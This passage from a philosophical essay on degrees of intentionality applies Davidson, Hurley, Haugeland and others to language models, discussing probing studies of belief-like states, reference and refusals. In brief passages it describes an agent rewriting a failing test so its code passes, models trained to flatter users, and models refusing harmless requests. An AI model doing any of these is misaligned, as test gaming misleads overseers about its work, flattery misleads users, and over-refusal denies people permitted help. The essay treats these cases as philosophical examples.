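So two people could agree about everything a chess program does but disagree about whether it has no intentionality, full intentionality or 60 per cent of it.

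The percentages also depend on the weights. Suppose inference has a weight of 3 and each of the other conditions has a weight of 1, for a total of 7. The chess program then scores 5/7, or 71 per cent, and the bird scores 3/7, or 43 per cent. If having a stake has the weight of 3 instead, the two scores swap. The marks give no reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

Even without weights, we can rank the person first and the thermostat last. System A outranks system B on every set of positive weights only if A meets every condition B meets and at least one more. If B meets even one condition that A misses, a large enough weight on that condition will put B ahead of A.

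The chess program and the bird therefore can't be ranked, even as equals. If they were tied, a small improvement to either would put it ahead. But even if Toribio is right and the bird also meets the error condition, they still can't be ranked, because the program draws inferences that the bird can't.

Systems are easier to rank if each keeps what the previous one had and adds something. *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality* (van Hateren, 2020) proposes a series something like this. It begins with a minimal kind of intentionality, produced by a conjectured process inside an organism that estimates the organism's evolutionary fitness and keeps modifying the organism accordingly. Refinements that could have evolved then lead to the full-blown kind. If each refinement keeps what came before, the stages have an order, but the order alone doesn't show that the early stages have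 a smaller amount of what people have. They might have none of it, just as a foundation is an early stage of a house but nobody can live in it.

### When every condition is necessary but comes in degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give a graded account in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They set out four requirements for calling a state inside a language model belief-like. The state should be accurate and coherent, it should work in the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. All four come in degrees, and they say that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like.

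This scale measures helpfulness, which depends partly on us. They imagine a state that plays the role of a belief inside the model but that people can't easily interpret or measure, and say it wouldn't meet their standard. So a state with a middling score needn't have a middling amount of aboutness. Comparing a more accurate state with a more coherent one would also require deciding how much weight to give accuracy and coherence.

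Conditions that come in degrees can still all be necessary. A fire can be large or small, but it needs fuel, oxygen and heat to burn at all. To score conditions like these, we should multiply the marks instead of averaging them. A system that half meets each of five conditions would then score ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. A system that fully meets four conditions and misses the fifth completely would score zero, although its average is 80 per cent.

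Haugeland could accept this combination. He could hold that nothing has genuine intentionality without commitment, and still allow that committed people have it to different degrees. The combination also fits Searle's claim that people understand languages to different degrees and computers don't understand them at all, since the fact that some people understand a language only slightly doesn't show that computers understand it slightly too.

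### Davidson's matched set

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson argues that beliefs, desires and intentions come "only as a matched set". He discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. It's natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

The oak also happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. It is also unclear whether the dog can think of the oak as a tree, because that seems to require other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. Davidson holds that a belief has its content only because of its place in a network of other beliefs, a view philosophers call holism.

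Davidson says that anyone who thinks about trees must have many beliefs about them, but that there is no fixed list of beliefs they must have. This is close to the cluster model, and because "many" is vague, it suggests a vague threshold. Davidson accepts that there are borderline cases, but he thinks holism makes the difference between having some thoughts and having none "dramatic".

Holism rules out building a mind by adding isolated beliefs one at a time, but it doesn't show how large the smallest possible network of beliefs and desires is. Nobody can be a buyer without a seller, but a market can begin with two people and grow. In the same way, an animal's beliefs and desires could depend on each other from the start and still be few and crude.

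Davidson's further argument for a sharp difference concerns surprise. Suppose Ann believes there is a coin in her pocket and finds the pocket empty. A bang could startle her whatever she believed, but to be surprised about the coin she must realise that she had believed something false, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson thinks that only something capable of this kind of surprise can have beliefs, and that having the concept of belief requires language.

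Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to show the last step, and offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, because judging distance takes a second position. He thinks that talking to another creature about the same object similarly gives both of them the idea of how things are, as opposed to how they seem to either of them.

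The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined a case that challenges Davidson's view that thought requires language. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, has grown up alone and has no language. He heats a strange metal, but it won't bend when he hammers it. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire, and this time the metal bends. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs, including beliefs about his own beliefs. So if Arthur's behavior is good evidence of surprise, it is also evidence that thought doesn't require language.

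Roskies argues that Davidson's conclusion depends on an ambiguity in "concept of belief". On each of several readings, evidence about children and animals shows that the argument is unsound. Its premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

Couto (2022) defends a milder reading, on which Davidson is only a sceptic. He meant to show that nobody could confirm that a creature without language thinks, and didn't mean to argue that such creatures don't think. If so, his arguments don't bear on partial intentionality, since the dog could have full beliefs, partial ones or none. But this reading is hard to reconcile with a later essay, "The Emergence of Thought", where Davidson writes that dogs seem to him not to have beliefs, for the same reasons he is giving there.

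### What lies in between

In the later essay, Davidson observes that people have vocabularies for describing mindless nature and a vocabulary for describing thought and action, but that "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". A mouse with the right vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it. Davidson says that infants also begin by uttering words this way, and that they would never acquire a language if they didn't. He thinks there may be no way to describe "half-formed minds".

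Rakoczy (2010) counts Davidson among those who deny that there are half-formed minds, and objects that this makes the emergence of thought one big mystery. If there is nothing cognitive between iron rusting in damp air and an adult's reasoning, language and thought must somehow come out of mindless responses. This criticism slightly overstates the position in Davidson's later essay, which mentions intermediate steps and says only that we can't describe them. *Davidson's Challenge*, from Origins of Mind, takes that remark as a reason to look for new concepts, not just new words. Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, suggests that Davidson's idea of thought suits questions about knowledge but not the question of how thought emerged.

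The missing vocabulary doesn't favour any of the four models. Someone who knew only the words "tadpole" and "frog" would have trouble classifying an animal with both legs and a tail. But they could still say which features it had without deciding whether to call it half a frog, a borderline frog or not yet a frog. Similarly, a psychologist can describe which abilities a child has without deciding whether the child half believes something.

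Davidson describes animals that meet a necessary condition for thought but, in his view, have no thoughts. Some monkeys make different sounds for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond by climbing, running or hiding, depending on the danger. The monkeys are reacting both to each other and to something in the world they share. Davidson thinks that thought requires this kind of three-way interaction, but he treats it as something that can exist before thought, not as a small amount of thought. The monkeys' abilities alone don't show that he is wrong, because he already accepts that they have them.

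### Islands of reasons

In *Making sense of animals*, Susan Hurley accepts that acting for a reason requires holism but argues that a fairly coarse kind is enough. An animal's aims must combine flexibly with what it perceives, so that it can try another way to reach the same goal or use the same method for a different goal. It needn't be able to apply the same reasoning to every subject.

Hurley imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, infers that A dominates C, and acts accordingly. The same monkey might be unable to work out from similar information which of three trees has the most fruit. If so, it would have an island of practical rationality, within which it really has reasons for what it does, even though it can't apply the same reasoning elsewhere. Hurley's argument requires only that such a monkey is possible.

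A chimpanzee called Sheba may be a real example. Sarah Boysen let her point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave the sweets in that dish to another chimp and the rest to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount, so she kept getting less. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller numeral, which got her the larger number of sweets. When Boysen brought back the real sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount.

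Sheba may have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Hurley thinks a later experiment counts against this. It gave chimps a choice between a dish of sweets and a numeral, which should make self-control harder because a numeral can't be eaten. Three chimps still did as well as when both options were numerals. Two others performed at chance, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

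If Hurley is right, Sheba has a perfectly good reason for pointing to the smaller numeral, but she has it only in a limited range of situations, just as a shop that opens only on Saturdays is fully open on those days. This kind of partial rationality is different from meeting every condition to a low degree. It would answer Davidson without showing that any single thought comes in degrees.

Hurley also discusses rat experiments that make a single scale look unlikely. Rats keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even if approaching it stops the food from coming. But once they associate the food with nausea, they immediately approach the place less. Lever-pressing shows roughly the opposite pattern. Rats press less when pressing no longer gets them food, but once they associate the food with nausea, they don't press less until they have encountered the food again. Each behaviour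 adjusts to a change that the other doesn't, at least at first, so neither is simply more flexible. Hurley says that an interest in animal rationality doesn't require everything to fit on one spectrum.

People, too, reason better about some subjects than others. Suppose four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, people should turn over the D and the 7, but 90 to 95 per cent of them choose wrongly. They do much better if the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, although it has the same logical form. If systematic inference had to work equally well on every subject, the person in the table would fail that condition, and on the necessary-conditions model nobody would have intentionality. Hurley answers that people have a general ability that they don't always exercise, and that their use of language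 is evidence of it.

Hurley thinks that having reasons also requires being able to make mistakes, and that a thermostat's workings alone don't make this possible. She is inclined to think that mistakes become possible when a system is more complex and flexible and also has a function, for example from evolution. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this. Haugeland aimed his butterfly example at this kind of view, so he would still give the bird 0 for error.

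Some disagreements about partial abilities are only about words. Hurley says animals lack conceptual abilities because she reserves the term for abilities that carry over to any context. She wouldn't object if someone else said that animals have rudimentary conceptual abilities, because both descriptions attribute the same abilities to them. But she and Haugeland disagree about whether the bird can make mistakes, and changing the terminology wouldn't settle that.

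### When the condition is at fault

A system can also fail to meet a condition because the condition is badly formulated, so failing a theory's test doesn't always mean having less intentionality. Tang argues that certain theories of content have this problem when applied to degrees of belief, which are degrees of confidence rather than of aboutness.

In Robert Stalnaker's theory, beliefs resemble tree rings. In good conditions, a tree has ten rings only when it is ten years old, and because it is. A state is a belief that there is a pond on the right if, in the best conditions for forming beliefs, someone is in that state only when there is a pond there, and because there is. In Millikan's theory, a belief's content is the condition that lets whatever uses the belief do its job. If a belief guides an animal to the right to eat, and this normally works only when there is food there, the belief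 is that there is food on the right.

Neither theory fits a state of 70 per cent confidence. To put numbers on one of Tang's examples, suppose an animal is 70 per cent confident that there is food on its right and 30 per cent confident that the food is on its left, where it would be three times as nourishing. Going right is worth 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, and going left is worth 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, so it goes left. If its confidence rises to 80 per cent, going right is worth 0.8 and going left only 0.6, so it goes right. Both states are about food on the right. But when the animal is 70 per cent confident, it eats only if the food is on the left, so on Millikan's theory the state seems to have the wrong content.

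There is a counterexample to one natural repair, which says that in good conditions a person's confidence matches the objective probability. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. It's sensible to be 50 per cent confident that it will land heads, although the real chance is either 0 or 100 per cent. Nobody has reasoned badly, and there is no misleading evidence.

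Tang finds other accounts more promising, such as David Lewis's. Lewis attributes to an agent whatever degrees of belief and desire make the best sense of its behaviour, and like Davidson, he attributes beliefs and desires together.

Stalnaker's and Millikan's theories, as they stand, would assign no content to the thoughts of a creature that was never sure enough of anything to count as believing it outright. Yet its thoughts about food could be as fully about food as anyone's. If a scoring table included either theory as a condition, the creature would score 0 because of a flaw in the condition.

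### A robot that seems to meet every condition

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, raises the opposite problem, in which a robot meets a theory's conditions but still seems to lack something. According to the theory, a state is a belief if it plays the role of a belief in the system and carries the right information about the world. Anderson stipulates that the robot, Robby, meets these conditions, but Robby has no conscious experiences.

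Robby mines a medicine on a distant planet. When the medicine's price collapses, Robby's owner, John, moves Robby to another planet, where its medicine detector happens to pick out a valuable solvent. Robby still produces the words "medicine" and "I want to extract it", so John fits a cheap translation device between its language centre and its voice. People now hear Robby say that it wants the solvent. A second device translates what people say into Robby's old terms before Robby hears it, so Robby never detects the change.

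If the devices are part of Robby, Robby seems to want the solvent. If they are separate, Robby seems to want the medicine, and the devices are misreporting it. Anderson thinks the theory has no principled way to decide which is right, and calls this the composition problem.

In Anderson's parallel story, someone kidnaps a neighbour, Sally, and takes her to an alien planet. Her senses malfunction so that she believes she is at home growing flowers when she is actually mining, and implants translate what she says and hears. It would be outrageous to claim that the implants have given Sally a genuine desire to mine. Anderson thinks that her case is clear because she is an object of moral concern, and that whatever gives her this status, probably her conscious experience, also determines what her thoughts are about. On this view, a machine would need moral status before it could have intentionality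 of its own.

Robby's problem is that its content is indeterminate, not that it has a low degree of aboutness. The indeterminacy may depend on how little Robby knows. If Robby had learned that the medicine lowers fevers and that doctors give it to children, replacing "medicine" with "solvent" would produce nonsense. Anderson invites readers to imagine a more capable Robby, but that Robby would be harder to reinterpret, just as a longer coded message is harder to reinterpret than a short one. The translation device would also need new meanings for "doctor", "fever" and "child", so it would no longer be a simple accessory.

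Defenders of the theory might say that Robby's words come to mean the solvent once it has mined the solvent for long enough. Anderson replies that any particular length of time would be arbitrary. But that shows only that the change has no exact date, as we would expect on the vague-threshold model. His better reply is that Sally could mine for fifty years and, on learning the truth, still rightly complain that she thought she was growing plants.

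But a robot might also react to the truth by treating fifty years of its own reports as mistakes. Anderson could say that this reaction needs interpreting as much as the reports do. Still, the reaction would be evidence that the robot had its own standard for what counts as a mistake, and the example doesn't show that only a conscious being could have one.

Anderson adds a necessary condition to the theory's list, so meeting the others gives Robby no genuine intentionality. Its words have only the content John gives them. Anderson also supposes that the theory is right and Robby has genuine intentionality without consciousness. John has 25 relatives who will be homeless if Robby stops earning, and Anderson doubts that frustrating Robby's wishes should count for much against that. Anderson thinks people would still treat Robby more like a thermostat than like a person, and its intentionality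 would be a "hollow victory". Perhaps so, but this is a reason to think Robby's intentionality wouldn't matter much morally, and it leaves open whether Robby has any.

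## Language models as a test case

When a chatbot prints "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", we can ask whether the sentence means anything, and whether any state inside the program is about Napoleon for the program itself. The answers may differ. A fuel gauge's reading means something even though the gauge has no thoughts about fuel, and a dog that whines may want its dinner without the whine being a sentence in any language.

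A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic change these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further, for example by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly.

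### Whether the printed sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of that kind.
3. So what language models print has no literal meaning.

Their main support for the first premise comes from ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking that she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means one. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Only convention gives a string of letters its meaning, and conventions vary. "Boot" is footwear in Canada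 and can be part of a car in Britain, so a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as a thought with a certain content explains what the speaker says.

To support the second premise, they point out that a model starts from the same numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. Models of the same design can also learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers shows which kind of data they encode. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, it can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

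The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the layers replace a word's numbers with a mixture that depends on the surrounding words. In a toy version, each word has one number for animals and one for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "innings" as (0, 2). If the program averages each word's numbers with its neighbour's, "bat" becomes (1.5, 0.5) next to "cave" and (0.5, 1.5) next to "innings". A model can therefore treat the two senses differently, but this doesn't refute the second premise, since numbers that vary with a word's sense could still be about nothing.

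The first premise has a different weakness. If a model without intentions prints only "There is something in the boot", it may be unsettled whether the sentence is about a shoe or a car. As with the "0" in Haugeland's cipher, that doesn't make the sentence meaningless. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes more modestly that a model's sentences might lack *determinate* meaning. To show that they are meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their further claim that only a speaker's attitudes can connect a string of letters with the conventions of English at all.

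### Inheriting a word

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) think that a word's history might connect it to what it refers to. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke knows about Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read. His word still refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. A model that learned from the same sentence got the word through the same chain, so its word might refer to Peano too.

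Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a speaker may also need a "lightweight" intention to use words as the community does, the kind a child can have without being able to describe it. They leave open whether models can have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models can't, citing Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Kripke concluded that a person who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference.

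The aardvark example shows that a new decision can break the chain. It's less clear that keeping the chain intact also requires an intention. But the word's history can't be enough by itself, because a parrot that squawks "Napoleon" also got the word from people whose use of it leads back to the emperor.

Grindrod tries to say what else is needed, using two theories of language that he thinks don't require models to have intentions. One is Gareth Evans's theory of names, which distinguishes producers of a naming practice, who can recognise the named thing and add information about it, from consumers, who only use information that others have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks models are consumers of every name they use, because they have stored the information that goes with it and can use it flexibly. Evans required speakers to intend to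 take part in the practice, so Grindrod is defending a revised version of the theory.

On Ruth Millikan's theory, words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers. A new use of a word belongs to the word's history if the word's function helps explain that use. The parrot squawks "Napoleon" whatever the topic, and a very simple program might print the name just because it often follows the previous word. A language model prints it in answer to a question about Elba because its training made it sensitive to how people use the name. As with the series of worse and worse calculators, there may be no sharp line between the simple program and the language model.

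Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's theory requires even less. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever hold that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one starting list of numbers for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. If a famous boxer is the main source of the model's information, the principle implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a problem for the principle as stated, but Cappelen and Dever could amend it to include information from the current conversation, such as the customer's bank records.

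Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model would plausibly learn the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They use this to argue that models don't respond to meaning. But people who explain reference by history already accept that speakers can be alike on the inside but refer to different things. It's also doubtful that English* is possible. As McCarthy said of coded messages, a long text almost never has two sensible interpretations, and the training text is extremely long.

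### Users, developers and authors

If a model's sentences have derivative intentionality, they must get it from somebody. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers only pretend that a competent speaker of English wrote the text. They call the meaning readers attribute to the text "ersatz meaning". This differs from Haugeland's ersatz intentionality and is closer to Searle's as-if intentionality, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the text really means nothing.

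Readers can't be the only source of meaning. A company might use a model to summarise ten thousand complaints and another program to sort the summaries. A summary that gives the wrong delivery date is wrong even if nobody reads it.

Developers are involved earlier, like the makers of a fuel gauge. They build a model to answer questions in ordinary language, which is one reason to count a false answer as a failure. But the gauge's makers decided what every position of the needle would stand for, and no developer has done that for every sentence a model could print.

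The meaning of a model's output might also come from the people who wrote its training text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to copying machines. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy is meaningful because the machine preserves Carson's text, whereas someone who copied the book carelessly enough would lose its meaning. This is a good reply to the claim that a model's sentence inherits its whole meaning from an earlier one. But a sentence could also inherit the meanings of its words and grammar, which is how people immediately understand a sentence most of them have never read, such as "The vicar's tortoise has resigned".

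Of these sources, the authors and their community seem best placed to supply what words ordinarily mean. The user's messages can then do much of what Sita's intention does by settling which meaning applies. If the user has been writing about a hire car, "the boot" means part of the car. Users can also give words meanings that the authors never gave them. If someone asks a model to name a puppy and it suggests "Biscuit", no author has used the word for this dog, and it becomes the dog's name only when the owner adopts it.

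None of this would show that a model thinks about the puppy. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise say that Grindrod's argument could succeed without justifying the attribution of any mental property to a model.

### Whether internal states track facts

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict text. They think this confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving the goal. Evolution favoured passing on genes, and people came to track the truth, at least sometimes, as a by-product. Similarly, a model can predict text about Paris more easily if it has kept track of where Paris is.

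Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for a belief-like state (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) are partly a response to experiments in which probes failed. A probe is a small separate program that reads a model's internal numbers and estimates whether the model treats a sentence as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing.

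Even a probe that passes this test may be detecting something other than truth, because researchers have to use settled facts, and most of those are also widely believed and can be checked online by anyone.

Later experiments have looked more closely at use. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) put a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, before factual questions that a model could already answer. To measure how strongly each answer was present inside the model, they copied its internal states, one at a time, into another run of the same model, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model then mentioned Paris. The score for Paris is the proportion of states, across all layers and reasoning steps, that led to a mention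 of it. If 13 of 20 states produced "Paris" and 4 produced "New York", the scores would be 0.65 and 0.20, a difference of 0.45 in favour of Paris.

The table gives the median difference for Gemma and Llama over many questions of this kind. A positive number means the true answer was dominant, and a negative number means the false one was.

| What came before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
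| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A harmless mention, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

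In both models, the false claim had a larger effect than the harmless mention, and the encyclopedia had a larger effect than Reddit. Strengthening one of the answers inside the models steered the final answer between 66.7 and 85.4 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the models use these states, but weaker evidence that the states are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count a state as a belief if it guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true. But "Paris" isn't correct or incorrect until it is part of a claim such as "The capital of France is Paris". A model reasoning toward "so it isn't Paris" would also score for Paris, although averaging over the whole response reduces the effect of passing mentions.

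*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests truth more directly. It studies directions, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that separate true statements from false ones, either in one domain or in general. The researchers pushed the states of a small Llama model along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions made its answers more truthful, but the general direction made them less truthful. A direction specific to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, reduced truthfulness even more.

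The general direction may still be good enough for monitoring a model. So a state that lets people detect falsehoods in every domain might not let them make the model more truthful. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements of uniformity and use can therefore favour different states, and a model might track the truth piecemeal, with no single state that meets all four requirements.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes information inside a language model about whether a statement is coherent. The information is weak or absent at the input and predicts the model's own verdict especially well in layers 17 and 18. The author won't call it a concept without further evidence, including evidence that it helps cause the verdict.

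In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers, without relying on its internal states, and tested whether it helped predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that more capable models are generally more predictable in this way. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) had doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone.

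### Whether the states can be wrong

Herrmann and Levinstein think the possibility of error needs no separate test, because a model that can mark sentences as true can also mark a false one as true. Researchers can produce such an error by altering the model's internal state. For example, in *From Directions to Cones* (2025), researchers add a candidate truth direction to see whether a model's "No" to a false statement becomes "Yes", and remove it to see whether a "Yes" becomes "No".

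Haugeland wouldn't accept this as a case of misrepresentation. A model whose states someone has altered is like a bird with damaged eyes, which he would say is malfunctioning. He requires a system that works properly and still gets the facts wrong. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training text is a better candidate. The model is wrong about the myth if the relevant state means "true", but right if it means "widely asserted". This is the same problem as whether the bird's response to a butterfly means "poisonous" or "yellow".

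Training may help decide between these readings. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whose view Grindrod discusses, argue that predicting text doesn't by itself give a model the function of tracking the world, but that later training can. If people reward a model for true answers and penalise false ones, its states may acquire the function of tracking the truth. On this view, a model that still repeats a myth after such training is making an error, even if the myth is common in the text it learned from.

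Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training could make the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, when models were already impressive without that stage. But a minor change in performance can be a major change in function. Dennett's vending machine works exactly as before when it moves to Panama, but its owners give it a new function. If a theory explains content by function, it matters what the trainers rewarded, not how much the model improved. A harder problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière is that trainers reward answers that seem true to them. The model's function could therefore be to say what people will accept, and it would fulfil that function even when it flattered its users.

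### Keeping the distinction or dropping it

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* and Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, reach opposite conclusions about original and derivative intentionality in models.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* keeps the distinction, under the names "intrinsic" and "derived". It argues that moral responsibility requires commitments, and that commitments require intrinsic intentionality and the ability to recognise one's actions as one's own. According to the paper, models have neither, because they only turn text into probabilities and pick a token. It therefore doesn't count a random pick as a choice, or a different answer on a second run as a change of mind. It takes the same view of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or a score, not by recognising reasons as reasons.

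The point about randomness is right, but it shows only that commitment can't come from the random step. If a developer removes that step so that the model always prints the most probable token, the question of commitment is still open. The rest of the argument moves from a description of how models produce text to the conclusion that nothing in the process is an endorsement. But endorsement wouldn't appear in a description of neurons firing either. The argument needs an account of what an endorsement would look like in a physical system, so that someone could check whether a model has it.

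Choi rejects the distinction for both machines and brains. On this account, a system has intentionality over a subject if it contains a finite rule that keeps producing correct answers as the subject grows. A table of products up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries but doesn't include 101 × 7. The rules of long multiplication, together with the ten-by-ten table, take about 800 bits by Choi's estimate and work for numbers of any length. A system that uses these rules "knows" multiplication, while one that relies on the larger table has only memorised it. Choi thinks that language models and brains both know their subjects in this sense and that nothing further makes a brain's intentionality original.

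A difficulty for Choi is that correctness is relative to a subject that somebody has specified. Choi points out that 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems, so a machine that prints it is right or wrong depending on which system it is supposed to be using. If its users determine which system that is, its intentionality depends on them after all, and the distinction between original and derivative intentionality returns. If something about the machine determines it, Choi needs to say what, and the answer would be an account of original intentionality.

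### The book, the robot and the agent

Haugeland's early essay contrasts a book with the perfect robot. The book does nothing with the opinions printed in it, while the robot acts on its opinions and defends them. Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 claim that language models don't plan far ahead and have no robust way of affecting the world is now out of date. Developers use the models as agents, which search files, run programs and decide what to do next from the results. Unlike the book's opinions, an agent's records affect what it does. For example, an agent that records "The fault is in the date function" may edit that function, run the tests and look elsewhere if they still fail.

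Agents are much less like the robot in how they defend opinions. Someone who read in an encyclopedia that New York was the capital of France would suspect a misprint, but a false claim of this kind was usually enough to make the wrong answer dominant in Gemma. Llama's original answer usually held up better. A standard model also begins each conversation in the same state, so if a user talks it out of an opinion, it will still hold that opinion at the start of the next conversation. Developers can make an agent more like the robot by giving it files to keep its conclusions in. Even with these differences, a model does not belong in the same class as a book.

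The test in Haugeland's later account is whether an agent is committed to getting things right. In Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' experiments, models could often predict how dominant an answer was in their own internal states, and they more closely followed instructions for resolving conflicts when the internal conflict was greater. This resembles the behavior of the chess program that rechecks its camera image, and Haugeland would still class that program as ersatz.

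A more revealing case is an agent whose program fails a test. The agent can find and fix the fault, or it can rewrite the test so that the program passes. Both remove the conflict, but only the first treats it as a sign that something is wrong. An agent that reliably chose the first even when nobody would check, and said so when it couldn't find the fault, would behave much more like Haugeland's scientist. Haugeland could still deny that the agent was committed, but he would need grounds other than its behaviour.

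### Declining a task

In 2006 Haugeland said that a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. But many chatbots will decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and often give a reason. The processor carries out every step of the arithmetic that produces the refusal, but the question of whether a machine can refuse, like the question of whether the Chinese room understands, is about the whole system.

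Haugeland was thinking of rules that people write in code. Developers mostly don't program refusals that way. They reward a model for declining some requests and answering others, and some of them write principles in ordinary English for use in training. The resulting model usually follows the developers' policy, but it also declines some harmless requests and answers some it was supposed to decline, so the policy isn't a program it has to run. Users' instructions don't fully control the model either. Even when Llama was prompted to treat the user as authoritative, the true answer usually remained dominant inside the model.

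An obvious reply is that a trained refusal is still rule-following. The developers chose what to reward, and the model produces a refusal, like any other output, because training made it probable. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* would add that a model isn't committed to its refusal as a person is.

Training alone can't make the difference. An army may train its soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and a soldier who then refuses one still deserves credit. For Haugeland, the important thing is the soldier's ability to recognise that orders and duty may conflict and to decide what kind of person to be, which includes being able to ask whether the training was right.

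Refusals can be closer to this or further from it. A model that won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program is reacting to a word. One that explains it, but won't help someone shut down a hospital's computers, is responding to the request's purpose. It would be more impressive if the model could also identify a mistake in its developers' policy and keep to that judgment when a user rephrased the question or pushed for the opposite answer. Many models can argue for a policy and then, on request, argue against it just as fluently. A model hasn't reached a judgment about its duty if its answer depends mainly on who asked last.

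If developers trained a model to be steadier, critics could again reply that this was only more rule-following. That reply would no longer depend on anything the model did. It would be what Haugeland called the hollow shell strategy, and the critics would have to say what the model lacked and why training couldn't supply it. So refusals are evidence against Haugeland's argument from priority, but they don't show that any present model takes responsibility.

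### The verdicts

Most of these philosophers wrote before language models existed, so several entries in the table apply what they said about other machines.

| Position | The model's sentences | Its internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Haugeland in 1981 | Meaningful, because they make sense under interpretation | Possibly about things for the model, if it acts on its opinions and defends them well enough |
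| Haugeland's later account | Derivative | At most ersatz, because the model isn't committed to getting things right |
| Searle | Derivative, and really meaningful to people who read them | Not about anything for the model, so its "beliefs" are as-if |
| Dennett | Meaningful in the way that people's sentences are | Beliefs to the extent that treating them as beliefs works, so the model "sorta" believes |
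| Sloman | Meaningful to the model in some respects | They meet some conditions for understanding and miss others, and no further fact settles the matter |
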